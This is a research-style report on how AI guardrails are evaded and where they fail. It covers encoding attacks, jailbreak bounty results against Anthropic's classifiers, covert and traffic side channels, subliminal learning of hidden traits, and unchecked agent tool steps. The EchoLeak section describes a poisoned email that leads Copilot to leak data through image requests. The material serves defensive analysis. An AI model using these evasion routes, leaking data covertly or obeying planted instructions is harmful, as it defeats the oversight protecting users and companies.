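The most direct way to handle content whose form has changed is to change it back before checking it. For invisible characters, AWS recommends software that deletes them before the text reaches the model. In some programming languages, the leftover fragments can join into new hidden characters, so the software has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes. A minor side effect is that a few flag emojis turn into plain black flags.

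The model should receive the same cleaned text that the guard checked. If it receives the user's original instead, the guard and the model can still interpret the input differently, as Ptacek and Newsham's inspectors and recipients did.

Encodings and languages are harder to convert. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a converter in front of Llama Guard. The converter decodes any base64 it finds, translates Zulu into English, and tries every alphabet shift to find the result that looks most like English. The system combines this with extra training on manipulative prompts. It blocked 94% of 18,790 such prompts, made with ten techniques, while the best existing guard in the comparison blocked 58%. Its combined score implies false alarms on about 1% of harmless prompts. The converter accounted for about 19 percentage points of the improvement, but the extra training mattered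 more.

These are good results, but the converter reverses only three forms, and Zhang and colleagues tested 19. Reversing each additional form takes more processing time and gives the software another chance to misread harmless text. The prototype also sent text to Google for translation, so the converter itself became an outgoing channel in a system meant to keep customers' data inside the company. Yang and colleagues recommend a locally run translation model for real use.

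### Blocking what the check can't read

An operator can instead set the guard to block anything it can't interpret. AWS News Feed's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) summarises one version, a "zero-tolerance" setting that treats encoded content as a forbidden topic. AWS offers a similar rule for invisible characters, but warns that it blocks the whole message instead of removing the characters, and advises customers to test it on their normal traffic for false alarms.

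Refusing all encoded content removes the need to try 1,110 sequences, because the guard only has to detect that something is encoded. It also blocks plenty of legitimate work. Email attachments are normally encoded in base64, programmers paste encoded data into their questions, and companies encrypt files to protect them. A customer service assistant that answers questions about deliveries could probably refuse all of this without much loss, but a coding assistant could not.

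Blocking also relies on recognising the encoding, a step that Palo Alto Networks calls unreliable. The rule would miss an innocent-looking sentence in which one word secretly stands for another, because every word is readable.

### Judging the reply together with the request

A disguise of that kind often makes sense only to someone who has seen both sides of the conversation. If a user tells a model to call certain chemicals by innocent names, the reply looks harmless when checked on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on what it takes to deal with this.

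*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used two separate guards. An input classifier read the user's prompt. An output classifier read the reply as the model produced it and estimated after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete reply would be harmful, so it could stop the reply midway. Both were trained on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The examples included translations and paraphrases, and the input classifier was also trained to block attempts to set up a code.

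Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

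The prototype refused too many harmless requests for normal use. An improved version refused over 95% of a separate set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in later tests. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking fragments across a long prompt, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The large difference between the two worried the team, because attackers could probably find a disguise that weakened the model less.

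The team therefore replaced the separate guards with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps judging the reply in light of it. This cost 50% more to run. To save money, the next version used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, passed about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and combined the two scores.

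| System | Computing cost, with separate guards as 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

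A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. At the old system's rate, about four vulnerabilities would have been found in 226,000 attempts, so finding only two could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities where the old rate would have given about 19. But the questions, rewards and protected models changed between tests, so even this comparison is rough. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

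The saving in computation is much clearer. A probe reuses numbers the main model has to calculate anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole final system adds about 1% to computation. The probe should also narrow the gap in ability between guard and model, because it works from the main model's processing of the text. However, a company that rents its model usually can't build a probe.

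Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison and measured a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

These low rates also depend on how narrowly Anthropic defines what to block. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the biology classifier to catch almost every biology question and pass it to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the safeguards. Anthropic then added harmless uses to the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model in its tests. In August 2026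 the system still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

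## Can information leak when nothing readable is sent?

A program can leak information through its behaviour, such as how long it runs or how large its messages are. An inspector with the right decoder could find a secret in a disguised message, but this kind of leak has no hidden text to decode.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer has already stopped the program from reading anything it doesn't need. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from sending its owner the data it does need. Lampson pointed out that wrong results at least give the customer evidence of a fault, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

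Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could keep the data until its owner next runs it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Others use things few people would think of as messages. The owner has to receive a bill, and the amount could encode part of the data. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson coined the term "covert channel" for this last kind.

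Cutting the program off from all other software would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this quite impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed letting the customer decide in advance what each channel will show. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down to keep its use of the machine to an agreed pattern. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources. A customer who can accept some leakage could use fewer by only limiting how much information the covert channels carry.

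Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between jobs. The office agent described earlier might fail that condition, since such agents often keep a memory for later work.

In a covert channel the sender wants the information to get out, whereas in a side channel only the observer does. Random noise may be enough to protect a side channel, because the sender isn't trying to overcome it. A covert sender can repeat the signal or add error correction, so noise only slows the leak. Lampson noted that a suitable encoding gets information through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the system, however small.

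The ETH Zurich team knew of no DLP product advertised as handling covert channels. But in *Covert channel data leakage protection*, Cornelissen set out to build a DLP model for such channels by combining theories of information flow with the methods of practical products.

### How much a channel can carry

A free choice among N options carries at most log2(N) bits, where log2(N) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to N. If the office agent can set a ticket to any of four priority levels, each ticket can carry two bits, so 64 tickets could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The real amount is lower if the recipient could have predicted some of the choices or if other people change the levels. The channel's maximum rate is the maximum bits per choice times the number of choices per second.

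The US Defense Department used such rates to decide how much hidden communication to allow on a secure computer. It first published its evaluation criteria in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, and adopted them as a standard in December 1985. In the criteria's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the department called rates above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since reducing a channel further often slows the computer for legitimate users. It also wanted administrators to be able to audit, where possible, any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

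| Rate | Role in the criteria | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Time to leak a one-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 bit in ten seconds | Auditable, where possible, above this rate | 21 minutes | 2.5 years |

At 1 bit per second, a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) takes about 93 days to send. The 180 gigabytes in the lowest estimate of the CIA's loss would take more than 45,000 years. But a nine-digit Social Security number contains less than 30 bits and would take half a minute. A limit on outgoing bandwidth therefore protects large secrets far better than small ones. A small secret can also give access to a large one, as when a thief who already has a company's encrypted backup obtains the key.

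### Measuring web requests instead of reading them

The same arithmetic could be used to monitor traffic that nobody can read. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash tried to measure the most information a computer's web requests could be carrying. They developed the method further in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009).

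The method relies on most outgoing web traffic being predictable. A request repeats much of the previous one, and other parts follow from the web protocol or from what the server sent earlier. Suppose a page has 64 links and a user clicks one. The browser may send 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, but software that has seen the page can predict all of it except which link the user chose. That choice carries at most log2(64) = 6 bits. If the request also contains 300 bytes that the software cannot predict, it counts them in full, whether they are a search phrase or an encrypted document.

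In a May 2009 patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, Borders reported that its algorithms could discount 98.5% of the bytes in real web browsing traffic. For a computer that sends 100 megabytes in a day, 1.5 megabytes would still need explaining.

Encoding a file doesn't hide it from this measurement, because the software doesn't need to recognise the content. Compression can't shrink a file below the amount of information it contains. However, the software can't distinguish a secret from an ordinary typed message, and 1.5 megabytes can hold many thousands of passwords. The method would probably also work less well for AI agents, because they compose much of what they send, which would make their traffic less predictable.

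### Whisper Leak

Anyone who can observe a network can measure other people's conversations with AI models in similar ways. Chatbots usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but adds only a constant amount to the size of each piece, so an observer can see roughly how long each piece is and when it was sent.

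In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of successive tokens to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each token. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked only whether an observer could tell if a conversation was about one particular topic. Grouping tokens together doesn't necessarily prevent this.

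The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, with the help of a language model. They put each version to 28 commercially available models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies and used these to train three kinds of classifier to detect the topic. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test the classifiers on new wordings.

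McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by how many target conversations they found and how many of their alarms were correct, with 100% as a perfect score. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, but 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models. Grouping tokens may have protected Gemini, since two of its versions sent about 55 at a time, but one Nova model sent them one at a time, so something else must have helped protect it.

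They then estimated the results if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same 17 models, the observer would catch at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is their least certain result. For three OpenAI models, the estimated share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations would cause exactly that drop, so the test was probably too small to measure the very low error rates that real surveillance would need. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) also warns that these figures are projections. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could collect far more than two researchers did.

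McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined, and some never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add meaningless text of random length to each piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar.

In a test on GPT-4o-mini, hosted by Microsoft, this padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. It is judging its own fix, but its view is compatible with the 92.9% score, because a modest loss of accuracy causes many false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main test, for a model with a score of 93.4%, an estimated 2.3% of alarms were correct when the observer tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, which means more than 40 false alarms for each correct one.

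Two other defences reduced the score for GPT-4o-mini by similar amounts, but none of the three removed the leak. One sends tokens in groups of five, which worked much better on most of the other models tested. The other sends fake packets among the real ones, which typically doubles or triples the traffic.

### Later tests of encrypted traffic

*NetEcho* (2025) covers seven mainstream deployments and concludes that their countermeasures were ineffective in practice. Its attack tries to recover both the user's prompt and the model's reply, with a reported average success rate of 95%. These findings are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's more favourable assessment of the defences, although the two used different attacks and measures of success.

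*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tests how much else encrypted traffic reveals. The researchers ran ten openly available models on their own server, so the results don't show whether the commercial providers' fixes work. A classifier used packet sizes and timings to identify, with 97.7% accuracy, which model had replied. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log2(10) = 3.32 bits of information, and the sizes of the bursts in which replies arrived revealed an estimated 3.02 of those bits.

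The user's task was harder to infer. Using only the reply traffic, classifiers sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They most often confused programming with mathematics, both of which tend to produce answers in several steps.

The team also ran groups of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and medical reasoning. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic with its model could identify the kind of task 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. Even without message sizes, the observer could identify it from timing in more than half of cases, so padding messages wouldn't be enough to hide the task. These figures assume that the observer has a list of possible tasks and examples of each. When the observer's classifier was trained on agents organised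 differently, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

A company can use the same leak to look for AI agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a system that identified agents from their encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. But such a system needs training for each agent and provider, and it can't link the traffic to a particular employee.

### Secrets behind ordinary replies

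Someone who reads a model's replies may learn more than the words state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to disclose it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. They then answered harmless, unrelated questions, and the team trained decoders to look for statistical traces of the number in those answers.

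The best decoders recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded. They recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% for guessing. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable for numbers of four or more digits.

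The proposed explanation is that a model instructed to protect a value systematically avoids it, which affects its other choices. More emphatic instructions may therefore make the leak worse. A decoder got 5% of digits right from Claude after a one-line instruction and 64% after a long confidentiality policy. The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the instructions single out the secret for protection.

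An output guardrail that searches for the number or a paraphrase of it would find nothing in these replies. Keeping the number out of the model's context whenever the task doesn't need it would prevent this leak.

### Subliminal learning

In the previous cases, a person or a decoder extracts the information. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

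The experiment starts with a "teacher" model that has some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency toward harmful behaviour. The teacher generates unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They then train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than a control student does, even though the teacher's material contained only numbers.

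van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and tried it on new subjects. In the most striking case, they told a teacher based on the model Qwen2.5-7B to love Donald Trump and trained a student on 10,000 of its number sequences. The student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

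Other results were weaker or went the opposite way. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any subject. The team expected single-digit numbers to carry less than three-digit numbers because they allow fewer choices, but they carried more. Log2(N) limits how much information a sequence can hold, but something else evidently determined how much the student learned in these experiments.

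A filter would have had great difficulty with this data. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control's, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. Small differences may still add up over thousands of examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the small Pythia models they tested, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

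Researchers disagree about the conditions for this transfer. Cloud and colleagues theorize that a student model that starts with the same internal numbers as its teacher becomes more like the teacher when trained on the teacher's output, whatever that output is about. This would explain why they found no transfer between models that started with different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

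Tang and colleagues did find some, after trying many training settings. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
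| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts were well above chance. A shared starting point therefore doesn't seem strictly necessary, but without one, the effect is typically so small that a less extensive search could easily miss it.

A second dispute is about the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training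 all of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect is fragile may still hold for larger models. If so, subliminal learning would be an unreliable way to plant a trait on purpose.

The student may pick up a hidden preference without training on the teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a second model with a hidden preference judged the student's answers. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 experimental designs, including some where the student wrote only numbers. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the usual one.

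Choosing a teacher or judge from a different model family looks like a more promising precaution than filtering the data more strictly. Developers could also compare the student with a control on questions unrelated to the training task, because testing how well it continues number sequences would not reveal that it now favours a particular politician.

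## Which steps of an AI agent's work do guardrails check?

Most of what an AI agent exchanges with its tools is ordinary text, which a guardrail could inspect without decoding ciphers or finding hidden signals. But several of the main products for building agents check this traffic only if the developer sets up the checks, and they can't check it at all for some tools.

Three vendors document their guardrails in enough detail to compare. OpenAI describes the guardrail rules for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for writing agents, in *Guardrails and human review* (as of November 2026) and *Guardrails* (as of March). In June 2026, Microsoft described the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, its cloud service for building and running agents. Amazon Bedrock gives AWS customers access to AI models from several companies. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* (as of November 2026) covers guardrails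 that a developer attaches to a conversation with one of these models. AWS also offers separate checks that developers can place around an agent's tools.

In the table, "checked" means a guardrail with ordinary settings inspects the step, and "optional" means the developer has to add a check there. "Unchecked" means the vendor's rules leave the step out, and "undocumented" means these guardrail pages don't mention it.

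| Step | OpenAI Agents SDK (March and November 2026) | Microsoft Foundry (April to June 2026) | Bedrock guardrail on a model call (July to November 2026) | AWS's added checks for agents (June to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Optional, first agent only | Checked | Checked, in full or in selected parts | Optional |
| Tool descriptions | Undocumented | Undocumented | Unchecked | Undocumented |
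| Tool calls | Optional for function tools, unchecked for hosted and built-in tools | Optional, in preview, for eight tools | Unchecked | Optional |
| Tool responses | Optional for function tools, unchecked for hosted and built-in tools | Optional, in preview, for eight tools | Unchecked | Optional |
| Handoffs between agents | Unchecked | Undocumented | Unchecked | Optional |
| Reasoning | Undocumented | Undocumented | Unchecked | Undocumented |
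| Final output | Optional, last agent only | Checked | Checked | Optional |

A Bedrock guardrail on model calls alone would cover only the typed request and the final reply of the office agent described earlier.

None of the vendors documents a ready-made check on tool descriptions, the text a model reads to learn what each tool does. Another company may have written that text, so somebody could plant instructions there too.

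### Tool calls and their results

In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool guardrail runs only on the function tools (tools the developer defines in code) that the developer has attached it to. It doesn't run on the tools that OpenAI hosts or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. Those built-in tools can do a lot of damage. For commands and edits, OpenAI recommends pausing the agent until a person approves the action.

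Reading a command also doesn't show everything it will do. A program the agent starts may open its own network connections or look up domain names, and each lookup can send data outside. A guardrail on tool calls never receives this traffic. In its advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends separate limits on file and network access, and recommends blocking an action if its review times out.

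Foundry has four control points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two for tools were still in preview in June 2026, and a developer can leave them without controls. In Microsoft's example, a model has a guardrail that scans the user's input and the final output for violent content at the "High" setting. The developer builds an agent on this model and gives the agent its own guardrail, which scans the same two points at the "Low" setting and doesn't check tool calls or responses for violent content.

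The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. Foundry scans the user's question and the final answer at the Low setting, but it doesn't scan the tool call that the model writes, the content that goes to the tool, or the tool's response. If the office agent had this configuration, Foundry could flag a threat that the worker typed but not the same threat in a customer's email that the agent fetched with a tool. The agent could also copy the threat into a ticket without Foundry scanning it. Keeping the model's guardrail would not help, because guardrails on models apply only to the user's input and the output.

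The names of the settings could cause a second mistake. Low flags all content of low severity or higher, so it catches more than High, which flags only the most severe content. But Microsoft's documentation labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive".

Even when a developer switches on the tool checks, they only work for tools that support them. In April 2026 Microsoft listed eight such tools, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Bing. For any other tool, somebody reviewing the configuration would find a check that was switched on but inspecting nothing, as with Equifax's inspection device.

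Foundry also runs "hosted" agents, which developers package themselves. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* (as of June 2026), a hosted agent runs without a content safety guardrail if the developer omits the setting for one. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Foundry applies its default policy.

On Bedrock, a guardrail attached to a Converse call skips tool descriptions, the arguments of tool calls and the results that tools return. As of August 2026, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes this as deliberate, since these guardrails focus on the model's own prompts and responses. It recommends also checking incoming data before the model reads it, a tool's arguments before the tool runs, and the tool's results afterwards. AWS supplies sample code for all three checks,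 but it covers only text, so developers whose tools exchange images or structured data would have to extend it.

In June 2026, AWS announced two other ways to check tool traffic. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks at a gateway, which can inspect every call that passes through it to a tool, another agent or a model. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that developers can call at any step of an agent's work. The service returns severity and confidence scores, but according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it doesn't block anything, so the developer's own code has to do the blocking.

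The gateway approach is probably easier to keep complete, because a developer who adds a tool behind the gateway doesn't have to remember to add a check. But the gateway can't check calls to a tool that the agent reaches by another route.

The gateway software agentgateway, which can send traffic to Bedrock's guardrails, uses them to check tool results by default and tool-call arguments if an administrator enables that check. The guardrails can therefore process tool text, and the omission in Converse calls comes from how AWS connected the guardrail.

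### Handoffs between agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose one agent sorts customers' messages and hands refund requests to a second agent. If the developer attached a strict input check to the second agent, where the risk is greatest, the check would not run when that agent received a request.

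OpenAI advises developers who use several agents to put a check next to each tool that changes something, rather than rely on input and output guardrails alone. Human approvals cover more of the chain of agents than guardrails do, because the run pauses whenever a tool that requires approval is called, even by an agent deep in the chain.

AWS warns of the same gap in its own product: guardrails on each agent's model don't inspect the data that agents pass to one another through tools, so a badly configured agent can send forbidden content to the next. This gap could matter a great deal, because in the tests described earlier, El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in many more runs when they also counted shared memory and messages between agents.

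In *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the data software company Cloudera defines guardrails for a whole workflow instead of for each agent. Every time the workflow runs, the guardrails check model inputs and outputs, tool calls and the data that tools return.

### Selected input and hidden reasoning

A check on user input may cover only part of what the model reads. A prompt can contain the developer's instructions, earlier messages, search results and the user's latest question. AWS lets developers tag the parts of a prompt they want a guardrail to check.

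In InvokeModel, another of Bedrock's interfaces for sending prompts to models, the guardrail checks only the text inside these tags, or the whole prompt if there are no tags, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* (as of July 2026). The exception is the filter against prompt injection and similar attacks, which doesn't work without tags, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (as of June 2026).

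If a developer uses no tags, the other filters therefore check the whole prompt, but prompt attack detection does not run. Tagging only the user's question turns on detection for that question but leaves the search results unchecked by any filter. To look for instructions planted in the search results, the developer has to tag those too.

The Converse interface has a similar feature, but AWS's documentation of it is inconsistent. One passage says that once a developer marks any part of the messages, the guardrail skips everything unmarked, yet in a later example a word filter still checks unmarked text. The page also lists system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) among the checked fields, then says the guardrail ignores them unless the developer marks them. Developers who depend on the answer can test it by setting the filter to block a harmless word and putting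 that word in each place.

Bedrock's guardrails also do not check the model's written reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, as of July 2026. A guardrail might mask a customer's name in the final answer but leave it readable in the reasoning, which many systems show to users or store in logs.

A guardrail's own records can expose the data it masks. When an AWS guardrail masks a name or an email address, AWS reports the event with the same code as a block. To tell the two apart, a developer has to turn on a detailed trace, which contains the original values. AWS warns developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of their ordinary logs.

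### Why vendors leave steps unchecked

Delay is one reason. Microsoft estimated in May 2026 that each control point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and advised customers with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls. If an agent makes 20 tool calls, checking each call and response, plus the user's input and the final output, takes 42 checks. These add 2.1 to 4.2 seconds if they run one after another. That seems tolerable for an agent that spends several minutes on a complaint, but not for one that talks to customers by phone.

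OpenAI reduces the delay by running input guardrails at the same time as the agent, by default. But the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail detects a problem, and stopping the agent won't undo an action such as sending an email. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the guardrail, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky.

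AWS's other reason is that checking shorter text is cheaper and faster. It also argues that developers may not need to check their own instructions or search results from trusted sources. This argument is sound when the results come from a company's published manuals, but much weaker for a support agent whose search results may include text that customers wrote.

Avoiding false alarms is another reason to check only some of the text. A developer's instruction to a model to act as a banking assistant resembles an attacker's instruction to act as something else. AWS therefore has developers tag the user's text so that the filter doesn't block the developer's instructions.

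Finally, vendors leave much of the work to the developer, who knows which tools are dangerous. OpenAI tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own software, because agents built with its toolkit don't automatically get the review that its coding product Codex uses. This is reasonable, but every developer can make new mistakes. In March 2026, a sample in OpenAI's documentation had a reversed condition, which a single test question about maths would have exposed. The guardrail was meant to stop requests for help with maths homework, but it would have let those requests through and stopped everything else.

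Microsoft has a questionnaire that recommends guardrails based on what an agent does. If the agent calls outside tools, Microsoft enables "spotlighting", which marks outside text so that the model doesn't treat it as instructions, and also enables checks on tool responses. In June 2026, however, Microsoft's main guardrail documentation listed spotlighting as unsupported for agents, and unsupported controls have no effect on them.

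### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, already had several checks in January 2025, when the security firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, the poisoned-email flaw mentioned earlier. An attacker could extract data if the employee who had received the email later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the checks that should have prevented a data leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A classifier screened incoming content for prompt injection. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies. A browser rule allowed replies to load images only from approved addresses.

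The classifier missed the planted instructions because they resembled normal business correspondence, and the link filter didn't detect every way of writing a link. Data could still leave through automatic image requests. The software that displays Copilot's replies fetches any images in them, and the approved addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other websites. An image request could carry data to that service, which would pass it on to the attacker.

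The first two were accuracy failures, because a check received the content but assessed it incorrectly. The third was a coverage failure, because the browser rule checked the request's first destination but not where the Teams service sent it next. A guardrail on tool calls would not have caught the request either, because the user's own software sent the data after Copilot had finished its reply, without a tool call from the agent. None of the vendors' lists of control points include that step.

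Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral found no reports of its use against a real victim. They report that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, though Copilot might then miss relevant information. Both changes restrict what reaches the model. Restricting links and images in its replies would limit the data that can leak out through them.

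Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws in Copilot. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, describes one that, like EchoLeak, was classed as command injection and let an unauthorised person obtain information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its numerical score was only 6.5, partly because an attack required some action by the user. By the time of publication, Microsoft had fixed the flaw and had recorded no exploitation.

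Microsoft disclosed two other vulnerabilities in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, neither of which required customers to act. Fixing a cloud service centrally protects every customer at once, an advantage over software that each customer has to update. But the June advisory doesn't identify the channel that carried the data out, so a company that builds its own agents can't use it to look for the same gap.

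### How well guardrails judge tool traffic

Adding a check to a step helps only if the check can correctly classify what passes through. Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, tested this in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an undated article from June 2025 or later. It ran ten openly available detectors on BIPIA, a set of planted instructions with 11,250 examples in emails and 22,550 in tables, and on 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

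Results for five of the detectors show how much they differed. The article gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). The false alarm rates in the last column follow from these figures.

| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | 56% |
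| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | 1% |

Testing a guardrail on only one kind of content can be misleading, as Sentinel's results show. Sentinel had the best combined score of the ten guardrails on emails (0.87 out of 1) but almost the worst on tables (0.03), where it missed 98% of the attacks.
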